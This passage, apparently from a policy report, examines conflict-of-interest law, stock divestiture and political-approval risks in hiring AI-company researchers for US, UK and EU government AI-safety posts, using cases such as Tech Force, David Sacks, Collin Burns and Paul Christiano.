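The agency could reduce the legal risk by making her the technical lead on one project, under a career program manager who chose the program's direction. That is close to the job OLC had in mind. But this arrangement would waste much of the research judgment that made her worth recruiting, because the decisions that most need that judgment are the ones that affect her employer. Leave therefore suits an expert who advises a program or builds something for it better than one who runs it. If the agency still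 wants her to run the program, it should ask for legal advice on her case instead of relying on the general opinion.

### The dispute over Tech Force

Critics of Tech Force doubt that its members can serve the public while companies hold their jobs open. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who spoke to Nextgov/FCW, asked which employer a member would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), asked why the government was bringing in people who might be "beholden to an outside employer" after pushing out thousands of its own technology staff. If the new recruits are better suited to the work, she argued, they should leave their companies first.

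Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, was more worried about the law on officials' financial interests than about the ban on outside pay. He said that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. He also doubted that anyone could judge how easy recusal would be without knowing exactly what Tech Force members would do.

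Kupor argues that the government has forced people into a false choice between a public career and a private one, and so cuts itself off from most of the country's talent. Nearly everyone Tech Force wants from the private sector has stock or other deferred pay, and he says the program would not work if they had to forfeit it. He also thinks it is common sense that stock awarded in earlier years and vesting on its original terms is not payment for a government job.

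In April 2026 Kupor accepted that conflicts could arise, but he told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that "some modicum of risk" could be worth taking if OPM could contain it. As an example of a safeguard, he said OPM would not put a former private sector employee in a position to make purchasing decisions.

That safeguard makes sense for a software engineer, but a program manager's job is to decide who gets public money. A research grant is legally different from a purchase, and DARPA often pays for research through contracts, but the reason for keeping company staff away from purchasing applies at least as strongly to grants and research contracts. By Kupor's standard, the candidate should probably not run an alignment program while on leave from an AI company.

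Each side makes its strongest case on a question that the other mostly doesn't address. Kupor is probably right that stock someone already owns is not a bribe for taking a government job. Painter is concerned about what that person does once in the job, and OPM told the Justice Department to assume that this problem would not arise.

In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, CREW later asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor had broken ethics rules, how OPM chose Tech Force's partner companies, and what safeguards applied to Tech Force members who returned to industry. Kupor had promoted Tech Force while he owned stock in Robinhood, one of the partner companies, and in June 2026 he reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. CREW's complaint is not a finding of wrongdoing. Kupor made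 his April comments before the complaint, so they are not a response to it.

### The dispute over charity-linked staff

People still argue about who is really paying when the government borrows staff from a university. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) described how Ben Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had moved to the White House and brought him in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

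Critics have focused on CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan later helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

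Senator Ted Cruz had made a broader complaint in letters to federal agencies in 2024, arguing that AI fellows who entered government under the Act might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders rather than for the public. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from a professorship, complied with every legal and ethics rule, and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He also said Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

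The payment records support Buchanan on the narrow question of his salary, because the government paid for his time in the end. The link to Anthropic is also indirect, running from an investor through his foundation and a university center to an employee, and Anthropic's support for export controls came years later. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, and it doesn't show that Moskovitz or anyone else gave instructions.

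Cruz's concern still partly applies to people who intend to return to their home institutions. A researcher whose center depends on one foundation may not want to annoy it, even if the government covers her salary for two years. A foundation can also change which views reach government just by paying for some experts' careers and not others'. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so following the rules does not fully address the concern.

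An agency that repays the home employer in full and publishes the agreement would at least make clear who paid for the work. A $200,000 salary is 1% of the budget of a program that spends $20 million a year, so an agency saves very little by letting a donor cover it. Donor funding also gives every applicant who loses a grant a reason to ask whether the donor influenced the decision.

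## Clearing financial interests when someone arrives from an AI company

If the hypothetical candidate resigns from her AI company instead of taking leave, the company stops paying her, but under the assumed figures she still owns $2 million of its stock. A US agency has to address the conflict of interest this creates before she can make many of the decisions it wants her to make. She first discloses what she owns. Ethics officials compare it with the work she will do, then choose some mix of recusal (she stays out of certain decisions), divestment (she sells the stock) and a waiver (she gets written permission to take part despite owning it).

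### Disclosure and the criminal bar

New federal employees who award grants or contracts generally have to report their assets within 30 days of starting. A candidate taking an ordinary General Schedule post would normally file a confidential report with ethics officials, while one taking a senior scientific post would file a public report, which any journalist could request. The agency should ask for the same information before the candidate accepts, because she could otherwise learn a month into the job that her financial interests bar her from much of the work.

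In July 2026, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, exempted some career staff from reporting their financial interests. The exemption is part of a rule on "Schedule Policy/Career", a category for career staff whose jobs influence policy, and appears in OGE's *Public Participation Opportunities*. Employees who don't file a report must still obey the law on conflicts of interest, and may be more likely to break it by accident.

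That law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that she knows will have a direct and predictable effect on her own financial interests. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that she favored the company, and the size of the gain or loss does not matter.

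The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines these terms broadly. Personal participation includes directly supervising a subordinate, so the candidate could not hand her old company's proposal to a deputy and then oversee the work. Advice and recommendations can count as substantial participation even if someone else makes the final decision. Peripheral help does not count. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a corporation her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire.

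An official also has to treat some other people's interests as her own. They include those of her spouse, her minor children, any organization that employs her and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. If her husband holds stock in a second AI company, she has a conflict there too, which is a realistic problem in a field where many couples do similar work. (If he only draws a salary there, she has to stay out of matters that would affect his job or pay.)

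A candidate who takes leave is still the company's employee, so anything that affects the company's finances counts as affecting hers, even if she sells every share. Only resigning ends this part of the conflict, though it costs her far more money than taking leave.

### Which decisions count

Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a defined group of them. The examples in the middle column come from the regulation, and those in the third column apply the same distinctions to an alignment program.

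| Kind of decision | Example in the regulation | Likely example in an alignment program | If she owns $2 million of company stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It names specific parties | Awarding a training contract | Funding or stopping one project | She must stay out if it affects the company |
| It affects a defined industry | A rule for companies that run meat-packing plants | A requirement that all frontier AI companies give outside testers access to their models | She must stay out if it affects the company |
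| It sets broad policy | Safety rules for every employer in the United States | How much the government should spend on science | She may take part |

A broad policy can turn into a particular matter as it becomes more specific. For example, a plan for reforming all of American health care is broad policy, but a section that limits drug prices is a particular matter because it focuses on drug companies. By the same reasoning, the candidate could discuss whether the country needs more computer scientists, but a program to test the models of the five or six leading AI companies is probably focused enough on those companies to be a particular matter.

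Whether she could help choose the program's direction would depend heavily on what that direction was. An effect on the company is not "direct" if it depends on speculative or unrelated events. While she owned the stock, she could perhaps design a program to fund a mathematical theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals, since any effect on her old company's income would be years away and depend on many other people. She would have trouble designing one that funds a tool for finding dangerous faults in models the company already sells, because the effect may be much closer.

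A financial interest can arise even when the company is not an applicant. In another example from the regulation, an official owns stock in a company that makes the only lung cancer drug of its kind, and a rival applies for approval of a competing drug. The official has a financial interest in the rival's application, although in that case a small-holding exemption lets them take part. The same issue would arise in an alignment program if a university proposed a free version of a safety product that the candidate's old company sells.

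The bar still applies to her even if a $500,000 grant would make little difference to a large company. The Office of Government Ethics explains in its guide to assets that the bar covers any direct and predictable effect on the company's finances, including effects far too small to move its stock price.

### Small holdings and private shares

Officials may ignore small holdings of publicly traded stock. The limits include stock owned by the official's spouse and minor children.

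| How the decision affects the company | Most stock the official may hold |
|---|---|
| The company is a party | $15,000 across all affected companies |
| The company is affected but is not a party | $25,000 across all affected companies |
| The decision affects a whole industry | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all affected companies |

OGE raised the first limit from $5,000 in 2002 (Federal Register, 2002). OGE's list of rule changes up to August 2026 includes no later revision of these exemptions, so the limits appear current.

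The candidate would have to sell more than 99% of her stock to get down to the $15,000 limit. She would then have to watch the price, because an official whose stock rises above the limit must stop working on the matter, sell the excess or get a waiver. Someone who kept $10,000 of stock would reach the limit after a 50% rise, which is not unusual for an AI company, so it is simpler to sell everything.

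No holding is small enough to be exempt if the company's shares do not trade publicly. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its ordinary shares can now qualify for the exemptions. OpenAI does not appear to have listed, so an official who owned even $100 of its stock would have a conflict in any matter that directly and predictably affected it.

RSUs never qualify, even at a listed company, because they are not yet shares. They create a conflict from the day the employee receives them, even before they vest, according to the corporate employment guide in the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024). The conflict ends if the employee forfeits them. So if the candidate resigns, she loses her $1.2 million in unvested RSUs but no longer has to clear them. If she takes leave, she has to deal with the RSUs until they have all vested, and then with the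 shares.

She can own any amount of a diversified mutual fund, even if the fund holds shares in her old company. But if her decisions could affect companies in a particular sector, she and her family may hold at most $50,000 in total in funds that concentrate on that sector. She could therefore move her $2 million into a broad index fund but not into a fund of AI companies.

### The one-year rule on a former employer

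A former employee may still feel loyal to her company after selling her last share. A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, deals with this. For one year after she leaves, she has a "covered relationship" with the company. If the company is a party to a matter, or represents a party, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should not work on the matter unless the agency authorizes her to.

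This rule is much narrower than the criminal bar. It applies only to matters in which the company is a party or representative, so during that year she could still work on a program affecting the whole industry if she had sold her stock. The agency can also authorize her to handle a specific proposal if its need for her outweighs the likely damage to public confidence. It might do so for a technical question that no one else on staff understands, but probably not for choosing between her old company and its closest rival.

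The year starts when she leaves the company, not when she joins the government. The first call opens nine months into her term on the calendar assumed earlier. If she joins three months after resigning, the year ends as the call opens. If she joins the day after resigning, it ends three months into the selection stage. If the agency plans the first awards for after that date, this rule would limit her role very little.

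The company could make things worse by letting some of her unvested stock vest early because she is going to work for the government. If this special benefit is worth more than $10,000, she may have to stay out of matters involving the company for two years, which is her entire term. If the company does this after she has started the job, it may also break the ban on outside pay. The Office of Government Ethics is less concerned if the company was following an existing policy that treats people entering government no better than anyone else.

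Early vesting has some precedent. In its 2026 opinion on Tech Force, the Office of Legal Counsel described approving such an arrangement in 2002 under the law on outside pay. The company involved had made similar agreements with former employees who needed them for accounting reasons or to divide property in a divorce, which suggested that it was not trying to reward government service.

### Selling the stock

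The candidate can sell her stock voluntarily, or the agency can order her to sell it if the conflict with her duties is substantial. Once she has sold it, that stock no longer keeps her out of any decision.

A forced sale can cause a large tax bill, so OGE can issue a certificate of divestiture. The certificate lets an employee postpone tax on the gain if she puts the proceeds into US Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The new investment takes over the old one's purchase price for tax purposes, so the tax comes due when she sells the new investment.

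Suppose the candidate's $2 million of stock was worth $500,000 when it vested, and her combined tax rate on the gain is 30%. Without a certificate, she would owe $450,000 in tax and have $1.55 million left to invest. A certificate would let her invest the full $2 million now and pay the $450,000 later. At an assumed return of 5% a year, the extra $450,000 would earn about $46,000 before tax during her two-year term. The certificate therefore helps her, but by much less than $450,000 unless she keeps the new investment for decades.

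A candidate has to get the certificate before she sells, and only government employees and their close family are eligible. If she conscientiously sells everything before her first day, she could lose the tax benefit. She would do better to start the job, stay out of matters affecting the company, get the certificate and then sell. The agency needs to tell her this early, because selling first is the natural thing to do.

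A certificate of divestiture doesn't compensate a candidate for gains missed after selling, such as those from the rise in Anthropic's stock price in 2026. A candidate who expects another rise like that may mind selling the stock more than taking a cut in salary.

Shares the candidate can't freely sell are the hardest to clear. A private company often has to approve any transfer, and employees may have to wait for it to arrange a sale. A stock market listing does not solve this immediately. Under the staged selling limits that applied to some Anthropic holders, and at a constant share price, she would still own $1.8 million of stock after the first stage and $1.1 million after the second. She would have to stay out of matters affecting the company until she could sell the rest.

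The agency could ask the company to release her shares early or buy them back at a fair price. The company can also pay out other fully vested stock-based awards early, because she is already entitled to the money. OGE advises ethics officials to consider reducing the payment if it arrives much earlier than planned. The company might not cooperate, since it has little reason to help a valuable researcher leave. She could also give the shares away, but that is a lot to ask of someone taking a job that pays $200,000.

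### Waivers and David Sacks

The official who appoints her can grant a waiver instead. She must first disclose the interest fully, and the official must then decide in writing, before she acts, that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Stock worth ten times her government salary would be hard to describe that way, especially if her job were mostly decisions affecting the company. A narrower waiver is easier to defend, such as one that lets her help design an industry-wide testing program while a colleague handles every proposal from her old company.

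David Sacks's case shows how extensive waivers can be. Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve at most 130 days in a year. The White House gave him a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, of which at least $85 million was his own.

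Sacks kept many other investments. In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology holdings, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed its account, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. Selling hundreds of small stakes in private companies would probably have been slow and expensive, and the administration wanted somebody who knew the industry well.

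But a waiver only makes it legal for the official to act, and she still has the same reasons to favor the company. The public also has to trust whoever granted it, and in Sacks's case that person worked for the president who wanted him in the job. A program manager has less power over national policy than Sacks had, but more direct control over who gets money. If an agency waived the rule for her $2 million in stock, every losing applicant would have a reason to doubt the result.

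### The candidate's 40 proposals

Suppose the candidate's program receives 40 proposals, and her former company is a party to 12 of them, as an applicant or a paid partner. Another 6 come from other organizations but would directly and predictably affect the company's business, and the remaining 22 would not.

| Her situation | The 12 with her company | The 6 that affect it | The other 22 | Proposals she can decide |
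|---|---|---|---|---|
| She resigned and kept the stock | No | No | Yes | 22, for her whole term |
| She is on leave and sold her shares | No | No | Yes | 22, for her whole term |
| She resigned and sold, less than a year ago | Only if the agency authorizes it | Yes | Yes | 28, or up to 40 with authorization |
| She resigned more than a year ago and sold | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 |

The criminal bar applies for as long as she holds the stock, even after the one-year rule expires. If she keeps it, she would be unable to take part in 18 of the 40 decisions, including some of those she knows most about.

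Even 22 may be too high. All 40 proposals normally compete for the same money, so supporting a university's proposal makes the company less likely to win a grant. In the regulation's example of a contract competition, an official who owns too much stock in one bidder may not evaluate any of the bids. An ethics official might apply the same reasoning to a grant competition and bar her from deciding on any of the 40 proposals.

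The agency could try to avoid this by splitting the budget before anyone reads the proposals. A colleague would decide how much money to set aside for the 18 proposals that affect the company and choose the winners among them. The candidate would choose among the other 22, using a separate budget. This might work for one round of grants, but the program would no longer have one person comparing all the options, which was a large part of the reason for hiring her.

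Richard Painter, the ethics lawyer who criticized Tech Force, told Nextgov/FCW that he was not going to have an ethics lawyer "babysit" such an official. His objection seems right for a program manager whose work would raise the issue every week, but less so for an engineer who rebuilds a benefits website and might never need the lawyer.

### British and European rules

British civil servants work under less detailed rules. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares they or their spouse or children own that they could make more valuable through their official position. They must then follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell the shares. The Code sets no fixed limit like the American $15,000, and a department can choose a remedy that suits the job.

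The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not say in its description of itself how it treats recruits' shares in AI companies, but the general civil service rules apply to its staff. A researcher who tests a company's models before release while owning $2 million of its stock should expect AISI to tell her to sell the stock or work on another company's models. AISI could help candidates by publishing how it usually handles shareholdings, since many of them will need to know.

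Britain seems to have no equivalent of the certificate of divestiture. A 24% tax on the candidate's assumed gain of $1.5 million would cost her $360,000 in the year she sold. This may help explain why a department would prefer to move someone to different work, although it is much easier to reassign one of AISI's 100 or so technical staff than the only manager of a program.

The EU checks for conflicts of interest before it hires. Article 11 of its Staff Regulations requires candidates to report any actual or potential conflict, and the institution must consider whether it would impair their independence. Article 11a bars officials from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. It also bars them from keeping a substantial interest in a company that is subject to their institution's authority or has dealings with it, if that interest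 might impair their independence. These rules also apply to the temporary and contract staff that the EU AI Office hires.

A new official at the AI Office would almost certainly have to sell a $2 million stake in a company that the Office supervises. Under the regulations, the Commission decides the amount, as the department does under the British rules. This discretion avoids absurd results over tiny holdings. The American limits are more predictable, so a candidate can work out before she applies what she would have to sell.

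### Expertise and bias at the National Institutes of Health

Recusal removes a person's expertise from a decision along with their bias. Danielle Li measured both among grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She used almost 100,000 applications from 1992 to 2005, assessed at more than 2,000 committee meetings.

Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant's work if the reviewer had cited it in the previous five years. Applicants whose work reviewers cite are often better scientists, so she could not simply compare them with everyone else. Instead, she used the difference between each committee's permanent and temporary members. They have similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence over the committee's scores.

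Suppose two permanent members of a review committee have cited applicant A, while one permanent and one temporary member have cited applicant B. The applicants look about equally well known to the committee, but A has one more permanent member from their own area, and permanent members have more influence. If A does better than B with work of the same quality, the difference suggests bias.

To measure the quality of proposals, including those NIH rejected, Li counted citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic around the time of the application. These papers came out too early for the grant to have funded them, so winning it could not explain their citations.

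Reviewers favored work close to their own. Each additional permanent member from the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by a few percent for work of the same quality. But these reviewers were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones in their area, and this effect was slightly larger than the favoritism. Li estimated that without the influence of reviewers close to an applicant's work, the research NIH funded would have been about 2% to 3% worse, as measured by publications and citations.

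This is a good argument against excluding people because they work in the same area as an applicant, but much weaker evidence about stock. A reviewer in Li's study might enjoy seeing their own subject succeed, but the candidate could gain a lot of money if her company succeeds. NIH also already excluded reviewers with close professional or financial ties to an applicant, so Li measured the bias that remained with ordinary conflict rules in place. Her results do not show what would happen without those rules.

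A committee also dilutes one member's bias, while an ARPA-style program manager may decide alone, so her knowledge and bias both have more influence than a single reviewer's. Another weakness of citations is that they reward popular research, which may not make AI safer.

Recusing the candidate from a few proposals would probably do the program little harm. Suppose the agency will fund 3 of the 12 proposals that involve her old company, and that 40% of the projects she chose would succeed, compared with 30% of those a colleague chose. If she stays out, the program loses 0.3 of a successful project on average. That loss seems acceptable in return for a decision that other applicants can trust, and a colleague who is better at choosing projects could reduce it further.

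Recusing her from decisions about the program's direction does far more harm. If she can't help decide whether to fund tests of frontier models, or whether to stop a line of work that industry has overtaken, the agency loses the judgment it was willing to pay extra for. If section 208 applies, she can't even give informal advice on those questions, because advice can count as participation. So for a program manager who keeps a large holding, recusal would remove more judgment than bias, but only because she could sell the stock instead, which would remove most of the financial bias and let the agency keep her judgment.

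### Friends, co-authors and research agendas

Selling stock does not address conflicts that come from a candidate's friendships. The one-year rule covers her former company but does not automatically cover a former colleague who has since moved to a university. The impartiality regulation lets an employee ask for advice about any other relationship that could raise doubts about her impartiality, and an official who is about to judge a close friend's proposal should ask for it.

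Funding agencies often set firmer rules for co-authors. The NSF asks applicants to list the people they have published with in the previous four years, so that it can avoid choosing them as reviewers. This is sensible for choosing three reviewers from a large field, but it is harder to apply to a program manager in alignment research, where papers often have many authors and a well-connected researcher may know half the applicants.

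Suppose 12 of the candidate's 40 proposals involve her old company, 10 include a recent co-author, and 4 fall into both groups. If she stays out of both groups, she loses 18 of her 40 decisions, even if she has sold her stock. After a year, her tie to the company no longer disqualifies her, but a strict rule on co-authors would still remove 10 decisions, a quarter of the total.

Li's results suggest using a lighter rule for distant connections. An agency could keep a new hire out of decisions about her closest collaborators but let her judge someone who shared a 30-author paper with her, as long as she tells her colleagues about the connection. A second official could review those decisions with her. The agency could then still use some of what she knows about people's work, including whose published results other researchers have failed to reproduce.

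Loyalty to a research agenda is a different kind of conflict, because an ARPA-style agency often hires someone for that loyalty, as ARIA did with Dalrymple. A manager who has spent five years trying to understand the internal workings of AI models may fund too much of that research, even if she makes no money from it and helps no friends. A conflict rule that kept her out of those decisions would defeat the purpose of hiring her.

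The agency can still make the bias easier to see. It could ask her to write down, before the first call for proposals, what result would persuade her to stop funding her favorite approach. One of her outside reviewers should be a serious critic of that approach, and she should have to answer the critic in writing when she overrules them. She may still be wrong, but the agency would find out sooner, and her successor would know her reasons.

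## Securing political approval for the appointment

A researcher who discloses everything she owns and agrees to sell her stock can still lose a government job because a senior official objects to where she used to work. This seems to have happened to Collin Burns in April 2026, when the US Commerce Department picked him to run its AI testing center (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) and replaced him within days.

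### Four days in April

At OpenAI, Burns was lead author on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested whether a weaker AI model can usefully supervise a stronger one. According to his LinkedIn profile, which MeriTalk checked, he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024.

By the time Commerce chose him, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth also announced that organizations doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

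Burns started work on Monday, April 20. The White House pushed him out on Thursday, April 23, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, as Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) recounts.

The Commerce Department described the change differently. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on April 23 that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. A correction removed the article's original statement that Burns would leave the center, perhaps because the department did not consider him to have joined.

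Both accounts could be partly true. New staff often have paperwork to finish after their first day, so Burns could have been at work on Monday and still onboarding on Thursday. The accounts differ mainly on who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal later supported the Post's version. Its June article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign and that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason. The evidence that the White House forced him out is fairly good, but the evidence about its motive is weaker because it comes from unnamed people describing other people's reasons.

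According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that the White House acted after it realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic. That job was public on LinkedIn. Either Commerce did not tell the people who would object, or those people did not pay attention until he arrived.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has since joined OpenAI, said that Burns gave up Anthropic stock to take the job. The amount does not appear to be public, and neither Burns nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed the claim. If the same thing happened to the hypothetical candidate, she would forfeit an assumed $1.2 million of unvested stock and receive four days' pay, about $3,000.

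### The center after Burns

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had also served as acting head of ARPA-E, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He was an experienced science administrator rather than an alignment researcher. On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after about three months. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had simply called him the next director.

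Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the center's acting director while still running the rest of NIST. Commerce said it expected to name a new director within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported (via ABC News) that the center still had no permanent leader.

White House officials had also begun to control what the center published. In May they told it to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, the Journal reported. Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies were to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The center kept testing models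 internally.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let the center publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the center's reports on Chinese models had helped American researchers and businesses avoid unsafe ones. The center had not resumed publishing by November.

A director whom every office accepts may still have less authority than the title suggests. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models a few days before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found little sign that the results affected the decision. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders appear to have influenced it more.

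The center is also small. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI), according to the Associated Press. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. AISI's budget is almost six times that. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the center's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. This could reassure candidates who worry that a later administration might abolish the center, but the White House could still reject a director.

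On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The broadcaster CNA said they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around the time Burns was hired and removed, so Commerce may already have been sharing control of the center when it chose him.

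Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the government to soften or suppress test results that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported it because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A candidate who had spent October winning Cairncross's support would have had to start again with Davies.

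### Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024

Paul Christiano joined the same body in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, despite objections from inside the agency. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. They feared these ties would compromise NIST's objectivity. One source also said officials had rushed the hire through.

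Commerce appointed him head of AI safety anyway. His supporters could point to his early work on training AI systems from human feedback, a technique companies later used for chatbots. In a statement quoted in BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of the institute's new leaders, "We've selected the best in their fields to lead this effort." This supports his competence, but the staff had reportedly questioned his objectivity. There seems to be no public record of anyone resigning over the appointment.

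Christiano outlasted the administration that hired him. Transformer still described him as head of AI safety in mid-2026, after the center had been renamed and Burns removed. One likely reason he stayed and Burns did not is that the staff who objected to Christiano could not overrule the secretary, whereas the White House could overrule Commerce about Burns. Christiano also held a technical job below the director, which probably drew less political attention. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

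### When a past association is a fair objection

A past employer is a fair reason to refuse someone if the job would constantly involve that employer and ordinary safeguards would not be enough. This was a serious argument against Burns, because the center tested Anthropic's models and his most recent job had been at Anthropic. For a year he might have needed special permission to work on matters in which the company was a party. Selling stock would not have ended his friendships there or changed the assumptions he had picked up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* warns that moving between an agency and the industry it oversees can also shift people's incentives, perhaps too subtly for anyone to notice.

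Elected leaders also have a reasonable claim to choose directors who will carry out their policies. A president fighting a company in court may not trust one of its former employees to judge its products, even if that person would be fair. This argument is much weaker for a program manager who funds university research and rarely deals with the company.

But the objection to industry experience, if applied consistently, would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier AI models. AI companies have hired much of the field and, according to the same Transformer newsletter, are now recruiting economists and philosophers who used to study AI from outside. An agency that refuses to hire anyone who has worked at these companies may end up relying on the companies to explain their own models.

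If an office that objects to a candidate's company ties would accept someone with equally recent ties to a rival company, its objection probably has more to do with politics than with impartiality. The reports about Burns mention no concern about his time at OpenAI, but that proves little, since he had left more than a year earlier. A ban based on the government's quarrel with Anthropic would exclude even people who had left the company because they disagreed with it. It would also deprive the government of useful knowledge, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model the same week Burns lost his job.

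Belonging to an intellectual movement is usually a weaker reason to reject a candidate than a recent job, because it creates no financial interest. The NIST staff still had a legitimate concern. People use NIST's measurements because they trust them to be neutral, and a head of AI safety who expects a catastrophe might spend most of the budget testing for extreme dangers and neglect other harms, such as discrimination by hiring software.

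Fear of an AI catastrophe led many people to take up alignment research. A funder that refused everyone with that motive would lose much of the field, including people who could design good tests for ordinary faults. Others can examine a researcher's reasons for thinking AI is dangerous, as engineers can examine a colleague's reasons for thinking a bridge is unsafe. It is fair to refuse a candidate who can't say what evidence would change her mind, or who plans to fund only her friends, but membership of a movement is poor evidence of either problem, and an interview can test for both.

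### Getting approval before the candidate resigns

An agency can't remove the political risk, but it can find out about most objections before the candidate gives anything up. The table applies four precautions to the Burns case, assuming the Post's account is correct.

| Precaution | What it might have prevented | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Brief every office with a veto before the candidate resigns | Burns leaving Anthropic, and losing any stock, for a job he could not keep | The White House's refusal |
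| Put the offer in writing | The later disagreement over whether he had taken charge | His removal |
| Choose a post with civil service protection | Some of the attention that a director's job attracts | Dismissal in the first week |
| Keep a deputy who can carry on | A gap in day-to-day leadership after he left | His removal, or the later halt to publication |

The first step is to brief the people who could block the appointment, so the agency needs a list of them. For a senior AI job in 2026, that list is long. Seven officials weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked at the center, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. It is also hard for outsiders to learn who decides what. The National Cyber Director's office has refused to release key documents on the government's voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's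 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The agency should give each office the same page of facts about the candidate. The page should cover her past employers, her stock holdings, her political donations, any public letters she has signed, and anything she has written that an opponent might quote. Each office should answer in writing, and the agency should not treat silence as approval.

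Even a candidate the president likes can fail if one office objects. In April 2025, Trump made Gary Shapley, an investigator whom conservatives admired, acting head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Three days later, Trump planned to replace Shapley, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The New York Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department includes the IRS, had complained.

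Consulting more people gives more offices a chance to refuse, and somebody may leak the candidate's name to her employer. Christiano's hire was reportedly quick and quiet, and it lasted. But if an agency skips the consultation to save time, the candidate bears most of the risk.

The candidate should keep her company job until the answers about her approval arrive. If that takes six weeks, she keeps earning her salary and vesting stock, while the agency waits six weeks longer for a program manager. She can keep her vested stock until she starts the government job, since she must be a government employee to get the tax certificate. The agency should check her approval again just before she resigns, in case an official who approved her has left.

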